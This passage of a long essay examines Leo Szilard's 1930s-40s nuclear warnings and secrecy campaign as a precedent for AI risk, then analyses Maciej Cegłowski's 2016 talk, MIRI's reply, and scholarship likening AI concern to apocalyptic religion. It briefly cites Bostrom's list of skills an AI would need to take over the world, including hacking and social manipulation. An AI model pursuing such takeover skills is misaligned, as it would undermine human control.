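By mid-March two groups at Columbia, Szilard's and Fermi's, had detected neutrons from fission and estimated about two per fission, which made a chain reaction seem barely possible. The true average is about 2.5. On 15 March German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. The physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day, but three days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold them back. Fermi intensely disliked the idea but said that this was a democracy and he would accept a majority vote. He asked the journal to delay printing.

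Under the plan, authors would keep sending papers to journals so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Patrick Blackett and Cockcroft promised support from Britain. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep it secret, but he went along. So did a Washington group working on the same problem and the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper. Szilard had no job or permanent home at the time.

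The plan still needed Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, which had published that fission releases neutrons, but not yet how many. Weart reconstructs why they refused. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team expected that if they waited, a rival would publish first and they could lose money for developing nuclear power. They also found it hard to believe in the pact, because neither Fermi nor Bohr had written to them about it and, as far as they knew, it came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A press release had just suggested, wrongly, that Americans had already published the key result. Joliot-Curie cabled that his opinion was "to publish now".

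The French paper appeared in *Nature* on 22 April and gave a figure of between three and four neutrons per fission. The figure was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, G. P. Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, physicists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries. On 30 April *The New York Times* announced in a headline that a bit of uranium could wreck New York, as Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts.

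Grace's third conclusion is that Szilard's secrecy efforts did better than his patent, and that they largely ended with this refusal. Weart's account is more favourable to Szilard because it describes the campaign's recovery in 1940. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper describing what turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. In June, Gregory Breit, a physicist who had discussed the problem at length with Szilard, used a National Research Council committee to get journal editors to submit fission papers for review before printing them. Within weeks, American physicists were censoring the whole subject without government involvement. Wellerstein considers this campaign Szilard's most important contribution because it led to lasting institutions of secrecy.

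Withholding one measurement may have had a large effect. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, also asked him to keep it secret. German physicists measured the same quantity incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

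Newer work makes this less likely. Physicists led by Park compared German and American wartime reports and found that in 1942, when the Germans gave up on graphite, both sides were using incorrect figures for carbon, according to a notice in the journal EPJ D. A shortage of petroleum coke, the raw material for very pure graphite, contributed heavily to the German failure, according to its sister journal EPJ Applied Physics. This fits Grace's fourth conclusion, that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

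### The letter to Roosevelt and the committee

Szilard next asked the American government to speed up the research. His letter to Roosevelt, signed by Einstein and dated 2 August 1939, warned that Germany might be working on a bomb and asked for funds for American research. Hargittai writes that it "eventually led to the creation of the Manhattan Project", and this is how most people know the story.

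The letter had little immediate effect. Alexander Sachs, a friend of Roosevelt's, delivered it that autumn, and the president had an aide set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, a veteran of the government's research bureaucracy. Roosevelt may never have read the letter, according to Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021). At the committee's first meeting, the Army's representative, Keith Adamson, suspected that some émigrés were trying to get public money for their private research, according to TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first*. He said that it took two wars to assess a new weapon and that morale won wars anyway. Eugene Wigner replied that in that case the government should cut the Army's budget. Adamson then offered $6,000 for graphite, which the committee took months to pay out.

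Grace's fifth conclusion is that Szilard and Einstein alerted Roosevelt, which prompted the committee, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Wellerstein explains that by about 1941 American officials had decided that reactors were probably feasible but that bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort. British scientists then concluded that a bomb might not be very hard for the United States to build, and sent a report, which Briggs filed away. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to America to find out why nobody had replied, and he and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley campaigned for action. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, took control of fission work from the committee, and by late 1942 the Army was in charge of building a bomb. The historian James Hershberg similarly told the Nuclear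 Museum that the United States began to get serious only in 1941.

By Ord's figures, the government spent about $15 million in the first three years after the letter and $1.8 billion in the next three. Wellerstein doubts that the timeline would have changed much without the letter, though he calls this speculative. A similar committee would probably have formed elsewhere in the government, and the existing one at least kept some physicists from taking other war work. He told Grace that serious historians would not find his account very controversial, but that he states it more strongly than most of them do.

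On this evidence, the government did not ignore Szilard in 1939. He reached the president within months and got an official committee, though the committee did very little. He had been ignored much more fully in 1934, when his case was weaker.

### Szilard in 1945

Szilard had even less success near the end of the war, when his physics was no longer in doubt. With Germany defeated, he wanted to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan, because he feared an arms race with the Soviet Union. He got an appointment at the White House, but Truman sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Palladium quotes Byrnes's recollection that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" made an unfavourable impression. Szilard also organised a petition signed by 70 scientists, but the government still dropped the bombs.

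In a report on the atomic scientists, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis concluded from this that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people were not enough, and that anyone who wants to influence such decisions reliably has to be the person who makes them. This is a lot to conclude from one episode. Scientists had more influence on arms control in the early 1970s, when their advice suited what governments already wanted. The events of 1939 and 1940 are also evidence against their conclusion, since Szilard changed what American physicists published without having authority over any of them.

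The 1945 episode is the part of Szilard's life that most resembles the position of someone who wants governments to control a dangerous technology, but the comparison normally stops in 1933. People use it to show that experts may be wrong when they call something impossible, and leave out that Szilard then helped to build the weapon and failed to control its use.

### What kind of precedent Szilard is

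The history partly supports Russell's use of it. Rutherford's public statement was wrong as a general claim, whatever he privately believed, and Szilard, who held no position in nuclear physics, described the essential mechanism five years before anyone knew of a reaction that would make it work. But Szilard was an outsider only by employment. He had taken his doctorate in Berlin under the Nobel laureate Max von Laue and had argued physics with Einstein. Others also expected atomic energy. H. G. Wells published a novel about atomic war in 1914, and eight weeks before the discovery of fission, Churchill told readers of a Sunday newspaper that people might soon harness nuclear energy, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*.

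A better example of expert error comes from 1939, when Bohr, Fermi and the French team all thought that an atomic bomb was unlikely for many years, if ever. Weart says they were "entirely correct" about the bomb as physicists then conceived it, which was tons of natural uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and no one had seriously considered separating out enough of it for a weapon. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that this was possible. The experts of 1939 had far more relevant knowledge than Rutherford had in 1933, and their reasons were sound, but those reasons applied only to the one design they had thought of. A person who dismisses AI risk because current methods cannot produce a superintelligence could be making the same mistake. Whether they are depends on what other methods exist, and we can't learn that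 from the history of uranium.

The more serious weakness is in how the case was chosen, since people remember Szilard because he turned out to be right. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and wonders whether a visionary is just a crank who later proves correct. Nobody in this debate had counted the ideas that experts dismissed and that then came to nothing, though there must have been many. That count is needed to judge how much weight an expert's dismissal deserves. As Palladium points out, Bush had to sort through a flood of wartime proposals from people who all claimed their ideas were vital, which gave him good reason to be sceptical about fission. Any inventor of a weapon could use the law that let Szilard assign his patent to the Crown, so a historian could in principle look up what became of the other inventions.

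In *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), AI Impacts began looking for cases comparable to Szilard's. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them out of 10 for how closely they resembled an early, unaided effort against a severe and unfamiliar threat. None clearly matched Szilard, who scored 7.24. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance came closest at 7.11. Preparations for a religious apocalypse scored 4.88, partly because the believers had acted only five to ten years ahead.

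The scores are rough, and they measure how early and how unaided an action was, so they can't be used to estimate how often such warnings come true. The leads came from internet searches, suggestions from friends and colleagues, and a bounty, methods that favour warnings people still talk about. If Szilard is the best example such a search can find, he may be unusual. Anyone who cites him to show what tends to happen to warnings made with little support is generalising from the extreme of the sample.

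Szilard's own ideas show the same problem on a small scale. His 1934 patent contained one idea that changed history and several that were wrong, and no one could have told them apart before 1939. After the war, Hargittai reports, Szilard discussed using nuclear explosions to reverse the rivers of northern Siberia. An official who had learned from fission to trust Szilard's foresight would have had to decide whether to trust it on this proposal too.

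## October 2016 to January 2017: Cegłowski's talk and MIRI's reply

Lanier had compared concern about AI risk to religion without explaining why the resemblance should count against a claim about machines. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, tried to explain why. On 29 October 2016 he gave a 45-minute talk at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference in Croatia, and later put the text online as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (Cegłowski, 2016). In December Cory Doctorow recommended it on Boing Boing, describing the story of AI as a "spiritual belief system" that made inequality look natural to the very rich. On 13 January 2017 MIRI published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, a long reply that addresses 22 of his arguments in order.

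According to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Matthew Graves, a new staff writer, wrote the reply, which was his first piece for the blog. A later copy of the post has the byline Matthew Gray. The newsletter came out within five weeks of the post, so it is the better record of whom MIRI credited at the time.

### The visitors in robes

Cegłowski's case begins with distrust of his own judgement. In his twenties he lived in rural Vermont and drove home at night listening to a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Years later he read an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man had believed each crackpot history he read, and then believed the rebuttal. Because the histories contradicted one another, Alexander concluded that he was persuaded too easily and could not trust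 his own sense of being convinced. He called this "epistemic learned helplessness".

Suppose a reader finds 90% of true but strange theories convincing, and 80% of false ones. The likelihood ratio for being convinced is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125. If the reader had put the odds of a theory at 1 to 1,000, being convinced should raise them only to about 1 to 889. A brilliant argument is hardly evidence for this reader, and Cegłowski suspects the same is true of many clever people who read about superintelligence.

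He then asks the audience to imagine visitors at the front door in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". Someone who takes the inside view questions them for an hour and comes away completely persuaded. Someone who takes the outside view concludes from their robes and beads, their remote compound and their speaking in unison that they are a cult. The visitors have a brilliant argument for ignoring this instinct, but Cegłowski says that is the inside view again.

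The parable is convincing because everyone in the audience already knows how such visits turn out. Their experience gives them a rough base rate, and robes and compounds are good evidence because they go with false prophecy far more often than with sound astronomy. For the parable to apply to AI, Cegłowski has to show that the people who worry about AI display similarly informative signs. A listener who followed his rule and always discounted the arguments of odd people would also never learn anything surprising from them, even when they were right.

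Cegłowski does not apply the rule so strictly himself, and he spends a large part of the talk on Bostrom's reasoning. He doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could maximize. Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus, so superior intelligence does not guarantee control. He rejects the orthogonality thesis because complex minds probably have complex motives, and he remembers a brilliant roommate whose only ambition was to play World of Warcraft. Recent progress in AI had come from pouring data into fairly simple networks, which left no obvious part for a machine to keep rewriting. He expects that an AI would need a long childhood among people, and that a lone genius achieves little without a civilization around it. Finally, he says that people who cannot build a secure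 webcam will not program ethics correctly at the first attempt. (This last objection grants that the danger may be real and only denies that anyone could prevent it.)

### "Religion 2.0"

Cegłowski compares belief in superintelligence to religion under the heading "Religion 2.0". He calls the belief a "clever hack" because believers don't have to start with God. They imagine building something functionally identical to God, so even committed atheists can have the comforts of faith. In his account, the machine would be all-powerful and all-knowing, and it would be benevolent if its programmers did their work properly and the Devil if they didn't. He says the belief has the same urgency as any religion, since people must act now to save the world, and adds that believers need money.

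In a note to the talk, Cegłowski lists four ways in which superintelligence offers immortality. A kind AI could invent medicine that keeps a body young forever. It could scan brains, including frozen ones, and run them on a computer. It could rebuild dead people from records and other people's memories. And if the world is a simulation, whoever runs it may have kept backups. He asks what other belief system offers four kinds of "scientifically proven immortality".

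These features are not equally good evidence. The machine's powers and the urgency both follow from Bostrom's claim, so they are no better evidence than the threshold and the supreme being in Lanier's talk. Appeals for money are only slightly better evidence, because people who want to build a sea wall also ask for money.

Immortality is more informative, because someone who hopes never to die has a motive to believe that superintelligence is possible and will arrive before they die, and that motive can produce the belief even without evidence. This debunking argument is more specific than Lanier's because it includes what the believer stands to gain. It applies best to optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who, Cegłowski says, believes he will never die. It explains only half of Bostrom's belief, since a wish for eternal life might lead someone to expect superintelligence but is a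 poor explanation for expecting that it will probably kill everyone.

### What the belief does to people

Cegłowski makes two claims from the outside view and moves between them without saying so. The first is about truth. He argues that something about AI alarmism as a culture should make people hesitate to take it seriously, even if they find the arguments persuasive. The second is about the effects of believing it, and he opens that part of the talk by asking what kind of person sincere belief turns someone into.

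Most of his outside arguments are about the effects of the belief. If trillions of future lives are at stake, he says, no other problem is worth working on, including malaria and war. He had heard something similar under communism, when people were told to put up with shortages because fixing the world came first. He now lived in California, which he said had the highest poverty rate in the United States, and he saw his rich industry doing nothing about it. He thinks the belief also encourages technologists to collect ever more data and to see themselves as lone heroes.

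Cegłowski calls the worst effect of believing in superintelligence "AI cosplay". Bostrom lists six skills that an AI would need to take over the world, including strategizing, hacking and social manipulation. Cegłowski thinks some AI believers in Silicon Valley treat the list as advice. His main example is Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to Cegłowski, Altman had teams working on reinventing cities and was doing secret political work to influence the coming election.

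All of this could be accurate without making a dangerous superintelligence any less likely. Campaigners against a real epidemic can be self-important, and they may neglect other diseases. But the effects do bear on what people should do about the risk, and they undermine one part of MIRI's reply. Graves argues that if the dangers are easy to avert, people lose very little by starting early, and if they are hard to avert, people lose a great deal by starting late. The argument depends on an early start doing little harm. Cegłowski objects that it does serious harm, because it diverts talented people and gives powerful ones an excuse. Graves answers that attention to one kind of danger will probably draw attention to related kinds. Neither offers any evidence for his view.

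### MIRI's replies to the technical objections

Graves thinks Cegłowski explained Bostrom's argument well but made some small mistakes. For example, Cegłowski says Bostrom claims that any AI would want to improve itself, whereas Bostrom says only that self-improvement would be useful for many goals.

Graves replies to the cat example that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier. He replies to the emu example that repeated contests favour the more adaptable side, since people went from chasing rats with clubs to using traps, poison and birth control. He accepts that people should not try to program all of ethics at the first attempt, which is why MIRI was studying systems with limited tasks and systems that tolerate correction. He also accepts that the roommate shows an unambitious mind is possible. But he argues that it is easier to write a program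 that maximizes something than one that stops when it has done enough, and that companies have no commercial reason to build an AI like the roommate.

Graves answers the point about childhood with arithmetic. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 consultations. Graves estimates that Britain's National Health Service sees that many people in 3.6 hours, so a program trained on one year of its records would have about fifty thousand years of a doctor's experience. A machine therefore need not learn at human speed where records already exist. But records may not replace every kind of experience, and Cegłowski had in mind an AI that learns by dealing with people.

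### The Wright brothers, cranks, medicine and Borlaug

Graves summarises Cegłowski's outside view as a point about millenarianism, and says that most people who expected the world to be transformed soon were wrong and often harmed themselves. Cegłowski had not used that word or mentioned any record of failed prophecies. MIRI thus added a reference class to his argument, and then argued that such reference classes are a poor guide.

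Graves's first example is flight. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because of that history would have lost. He says people have to "wade into the messy inside-view arguments" to get such bets right.

The example has the same flaw as the Szilard comparison, because Graves chose the Wright brothers knowing that they had succeeded. Suppose that one in a hundred would-be aviators was right. A gambler who bet a dollar at even odds against each of them would win 99 times, lose once and finish $98 ahead. The policy is a mistake only if the one loss outweighs all 99 wins, or if the gambler could have picked out the Wright brothers in advance. Graves believes that physics and engineering made it possible to pick them out. Yet Simon Newcomb, Clarke's example of a failure of nerve, had the relevant facts about flight and still got it wrong,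 so the inside view is a better guide than the history of failed aviators only for someone who can use it well.

The second argument concerns appearances. Graves agrees that people should become more doubtful when an idea looks cranky, but he holds that argument "screens off" this evidence, meaning that the evidence adds nothing once the argument is known. A dark sky is evidence of rain, for example, but someone already standing in the rain learns nothing more from it. Graves says that once he has heard a good argument for expecting human-level AI, he needs to give little weight to whether the speaker looks like a crank.

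This is correct for listeners who can tell good arguments from bad ones, but Cegłowski's point was that listeners can't. If an argument convinces readers almost as often when it is false as when it is true, it is weak evidence for its conclusion, and the speaker's appearance remains useful. The two men therefore disagree less about logic than about how well intelligent readers can judge long chains of abstract reasoning about machines that do not exist yet. Graves also appeals to authority in the same paragraph in which he says that argument makes authority unnecessary. He writes that the surface appearances look "pretty good" and lists ten AI researchers, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton.

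Graves replies briefly to "Religion 2.0" that people are biased, but that a bias does not settle a question about technology. Religion and medical science both promise to heal the sick, and medical science can actually do it, so to distinguish them "you have to look at the arguments and the results". The example shows that a resemblance to religion is not enough to dismiss a claim, but it depends mainly on results. Doctors defended bloodletting with scholarly arguments for centuries, and better arguments alone did not expose it. In 2017 nobody had results about superintelligence to compare, and Graves calls the difficulty of testing predictions about it "a huge problem".

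Graves's last and most general point is that a useful argument is more likely to work when its conclusion is true than when it is false, meaning that it has a likelihood ratio above 1. He imagines one clown who says that 2+2=4 and another who says that 2+2=5. A joke about clowns works equally well against both, while a proof that the claim implies 0=1 works only against the second. He suspects that outside-view arguments are like the joke. If Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder whose wheat helped to prevent famines, had predicted that he would save a billion lives, the outside view would have rejected his claim along with everyone else's, because almost nobody in history could credibly have said the same.

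As far as Graves reports, Borlaug made no such prediction, and rejecting one would have been reasonable at the time. A base rate gives the odds before anyone looks at what distinguishes Borlaug from other people who might claim to save a billion lives. An observer who started with long odds could have revised them as Borlaug's wheat out-yielded other varieties season after season.

Graves's next point is better. When a failed experiment does little harm, people can be wrong about every "first" and the experiment will correct them, but if a failure could kill everyone, the correction arrives too late. This argument is about the stakes and allows that the probability may be low. It also leads directly to what Cegłowski called a "parlor trick", multiplying an astronomical number of future lives by a tiny probability until the result justifies almost anything. Under that heading, Graves discusses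 whether the present could be an unusually important time, but he doesn't say how small a probability would be too small to act on.

### Cegłowski as arguing for a low prior

A more favourable reading of the talk avoids much of this criticism. On this reading, Cegłowski thinks that robes should set the prior, the probability that a person gives a claim before examining its details, but that they do not refute an argument. Quick judgements about cranks and cults have a long record of being right on average, so a claim that triggers them needs much more evidence than an ordinary one, especially when people are asked to change their careers because of it. Parts of the talk support this reading. Cegłowski presents the outside view as a reason to hesitate, and his comparison of the present understanding of the mind to alchemy is closer to admitting ignorance than to denying that machines could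 ever be dangerous.

Graves accepts the principle. He writes that people should start with a "low prior" on living at a pivotal time, but that enough evidence should be able to overcome it, since pivotal times such as the invention of agriculture have occurred before. Neither man proposed a figure for how low the prior should be or how much the arguments should raise it. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, arguments with a combined likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the odds to 1 to 100, and arguments with a ratio of 1,000 would make them even.

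MIRI's reply ends with five propositions that Graves calls cruxes, meaning that he would change his mind if he stopped believing them. One is that more computing ability could feed back into self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. Another is that there are strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that maximize an assigned objective. None of the five is about the people who worry about AI, so a critic who relied only on the outside view could not use the list.

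### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Each man brought nuclear history into the exchange once in a way that could have led to the Szilard comparison. Cegłowski did it in his opening words. In 1945, he says, as American physicists prepared to test the first atomic bomb, it occurred to someone that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. He calls this a "legitimate concern". Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy, and the heat might make their neighbours fuse as well:

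N-14 + N-14 → Mg-24 + α + 17.7 MeV

The products are a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy suited to single nuclei. Physicists at Los Alamos worked out that the margin of safety was satisfactory, and Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. He then introduces superintelligence as another possible runaway reaction.

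The question actually came up three years earlier. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Edward Teller raised it at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, and that Robert Oppenheimer went by train to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe, later head of theory at Los Alamos, told the journalist John Horgan in 1991 that he had made a quick estimate and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". In the interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe calls the idea "absolute nonsense" but commends Teller for having the physicist Emil Konopinski check it thoroughly. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.

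The best-known version of the answer is the Los Alamos report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, which dates from August 1946, a year after the test. Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which he has not seen. He adds that the physicists may not have used exactly the same reasoning before the test.

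The 1946 calculation compares two rates. A fusion fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The gain for each nitrogen nucleus is

G = ½ × N × σv × Q

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, v is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and Q is the energy released by one reaction. The factor of ½ appears because each reaction uses two nuclei. The cross-section, σ, is the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. Because nuclei repel each other, most slow collisions do not lead to fusion, so σ is tiny at low speeds.

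No one had measured σ for nitrogen, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated it. They assumed that nuclei fuse whenever they touch, and in one version of the calculation they ignored the repulsion between nuclei. They also assumed that every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV. G is proportional to both σ and Q, so these assumptions could only overstate the danger.

The losses come from electrons, which take some of the hot nuclei's energy and give off X-rays when other charges deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. A hypothetical region that gains 10 units of energy a second and loses 30 has a safety factor of 3, and it cools. They found that the factor shrank as the temperature rose but stayed above 1 at every temperature, even with the exaggerated gains. Reaching the worrying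 temperatures would have taken bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration", according to the report's abstract, quoted in part in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In a fireball that large, they expected the X-rays to carry off still more energy on their way out.

The physicists were less certain than Cegłowski suggests. They ended by admitting a "distant" possibility that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and they called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the missing cross-sections, and fusion turned out to be less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, two scientists at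 the Livermore weapons laboratory found that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

Even this calculation did not produce a probability. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying he had put the chance of catastrophe at slightly less than three in a million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) considers the physics of the 1946 report convincing but finds no basis in it for that figure. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

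Cegłowski argues that the physicists could answer their question because they knew the relevant laws, while people who study the mind are still like alchemists, so nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI. He seems to be right about that, but the lack of a calculation does not show that the danger is imaginary. Some scientists have taken ignorance as a reason for more caution. In 1946 the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman, who admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, worried that an underwater bomb test might ignite the sea. He wrote that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider.

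The story also favours Graves's method over Cegłowski's. Teller's idea was apocalyptic, and his colleagues tested it by calculation rather than by examining his motives for believing it. But Cegłowski could have used the result to answer the Szilard comparison. Within ten years, physicists in the same field had considered two frightening chain reactions, and only one was possible. He could have asked how an outsider would have distinguished Teller's false alarm from Szilard's true one. He did not, and he mentions neither Szilard nor Rutherford. Graves's reply doesn't discuss atmospheric ignition.

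In his passage on alchemy, Cegłowski imagines sending a modern chemistry textbook back to Isaac Newton, who would read that people had learned to turn base metals into gold, and that two handfuls of an artificial metal could destroy a city. He says it would be hard to explain atomic energy to an alchemist without sounding mystical. So by his own account, a true description of atomic energy would once have looked like the kind of claim that the outside view rejects.

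At the end of the talk, Cegłowski returns to the bomb test. He says that worrying about superintelligence instead of surveillance and the power of technology companies is as if the scientists had thought only about the atmosphere and forgotten that they were making nuclear weapons. In fact, the scientists considered both. A few theorists dealt with the atmosphere, and Szilard's campaign against using the bomb on Japan would have been a good example of the attention to real weapons that Cegłowski wanted.

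### The remark about Szilard's temperament

MIRI's reply mentions Szilard under the twenty-first of the 22 arguments, where Graves answers the charge of AI cosplay, that believers will manipulate people and seize power. He agrees that such behaviour is dangerous, but doubts that people interested in AI safety are more prone to it than other programmers or engineers. In any case, he adds, nobody would want to decide how much to spend on nuclear security "based primarily on how impressed you were with Leó Szilárd's temperament".

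In the main exchanges of these years, Graves's half-sentence is the closest anyone came to using Szilard against the religion comparison. Russell had cited Szilard to dispute an estimate of how long AI would take. Graves cites him to dispute the idea that the character of the people who fear a danger shows how important the danger is, an idea the outside view in Cegłowski's talk depends on. The example fits because Szilard came across as a crank in the 1930s, and anyone who had judged nuclear weapons by that impression would have misjudged them.

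The remark would have needed much more development to become an argument. Graves writes about nuclear security and containment, which governments fund because everyone now knows that nuclear weapons exist. An official deciding on that funding today does not need to consider Szilard's personality. An official in 1934 had little to go on except Szilard's personality and the physics, and at that stage a poor opinion of Szilard and a sound assessment of his patent would have led to the same conclusion.

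Graves had material for such a discussion, since MIRI had published Grace's case study of Szilard fifteen months earlier, but he doesn't cite it. He may have lacked room, with 22 arguments to answer. He also had little reason to go further, because he had just argued that the history of other people's predictions is a poor guide to a new technology, and a case built on Szilard's history would have relied on the same kind of evidence. The note that follows the remark quotes *The Investigation*, a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem, the Polish writer whose work Cegłowski had recommended as a cure for utopian thinking. In the passage, a character predicts that rival powers will build ever larger electronic brains to command their armies, until people can no longer overrule them.

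## The evidence that AI risk concern resembled an apocalyptic movement

Cegłowski's visitors in robes were invented, and Lanier named no actual sect, but other writers had studied real ones. A movement can resemble an apocalyptic religion in what its members believe, how they organise themselves, or how their predictions turn out. Scholars of religion had compared beliefs about AI with ancient texts several years before Bostrom's book. Most of what critics wrote about organisation was based on impressions. The claim that apocalyptic predictions always fail came from an online argument in 2010.

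### Geraci and the hope of uploading

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, made the most detailed comparison of beliefs. In graduate school he began reading popular books by roboticists and, as he told AI and Faith, was "astounded by the kinds of religious promises being made by scientists". In a journal article, *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), he named three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers feel alienated in the world, they long for a heavenly new one, and they expect to receive purified bodies so they can live there. For a book with the same main title (Geraci, 2010), he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of Second Life, an online virtual world.

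*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) draws the parallels mainly from four books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Ray Kurzweil. In texts such as Revelation and 4 Ezra, good people suffer until God defeats evil, founds a new kingdom and gives them angelic bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the suffering comes from the human body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. They expect that machines will soon surpass people, and that people will then copy their minds into the machines and live forever as software. With enough computing power, these minds will also simulate the dead so closely that the copies will be as good as the originals. In their account, technological evolution makes all this inevitable, as God's plan does in the ancient texts.

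These parallels are much more specific than Lanier's, because a person can think that machines will surpass people without expecting the resurrection of the dead. Geraci also compares the West with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and popular books on robotics did not share the Western authors' religious aims. If the promise of uploading followed from the technology alone, it should have been equally prominent in both. This is fairly good evidence that religion shaped Moravec's and Kurzweil's hopes.

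Geraci's work is much weaker evidence about AI risk concern. Geraci's other authors are Marvin Minsky, Kevin Warwick, Hugo de Garis and David Levy, and Bostrom is not among them. Bostrom's argument needs none of the three elements. A reader can follow it without feeling alienated from the body, and its most likely outcome is that people die, with no heaven and no new bodies. Bostrom himself is a closer match than his argument, since The Frailest Thing described him as one of the more enthusiastic proponents of a posthuman future. But his enthusiasm for human enhancement does not explain why he expected machines to end it.

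Geraci wrote that such beliefs matter to public debate "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions", and he did not claim to refute anyone. He also told AI and Faith that a scholar of religion may see religion everywhere, as a worker with a hammer sees nails. If a scholar using this method finds religion in most large hopes about technology, we learn little about any one of them from finding it there.

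*Future of AI 5* (2016), a blog post, applies the comparison directly to Bostrom's book. It describes "Singularism" as a religion whose day of judgment comes when people build machines that can build new intelligent machines. Its heaven is humanity's "galactic inheritance", including immortality by uploading, and its hell is death by killer robot. Bostrom's book does describe two extreme outcomes, but so did Szilard, who offered one British audience a replacement for coal and another a weapon to end warfare. A technology powerful enough to do great good can often do great harm, so describing both extremes does little to show whether a view is a religious belief or a forecast.

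### Hughes, an insider's checklist

The people who worried about AI had already published their own comparison to religion. James Hughes wrote a chapter on "millennial tendencies" for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), which also contains Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a global risk. Hughes was a director of the World Transhumanist Association, according to *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008). He presented the argument at that year's Global Catastrophic Risks Conference as *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases* (Hughes, 2008).

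Hughes took a classification from historians of religion and looked for its types in modern writing about technology, without doing interviews. Premillennialists expect everything to get worse until an outside power rescues the righteous, and they are usually fatalists. Postmillennialists believe that people must bring about the better world by their own efforts. Hughes noticed that Kurzweil's trends advance by themselves, through wars and depressions, and that Moravec's robots may consume any humans who stay too long on Earth, which resembles damnation. The chapter's closest example to AI risk concern is Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 called for scientists to give up dangerous work in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology.

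Hughes also observed that very few religious movements have predicted an end with nothing good after it, which counts against the comparison. Even Ragnarok, the Norse destruction of gods and men, leaves a new earth where a few survivors live in peace. The idea of an end without redemption became popular only in more secular times, and people have added one possible cause after another since the first nuclear weapons. The fear that a machine will kill everyone, including those who believe the warning, is therefore unusual among the movements the critics had in mind.

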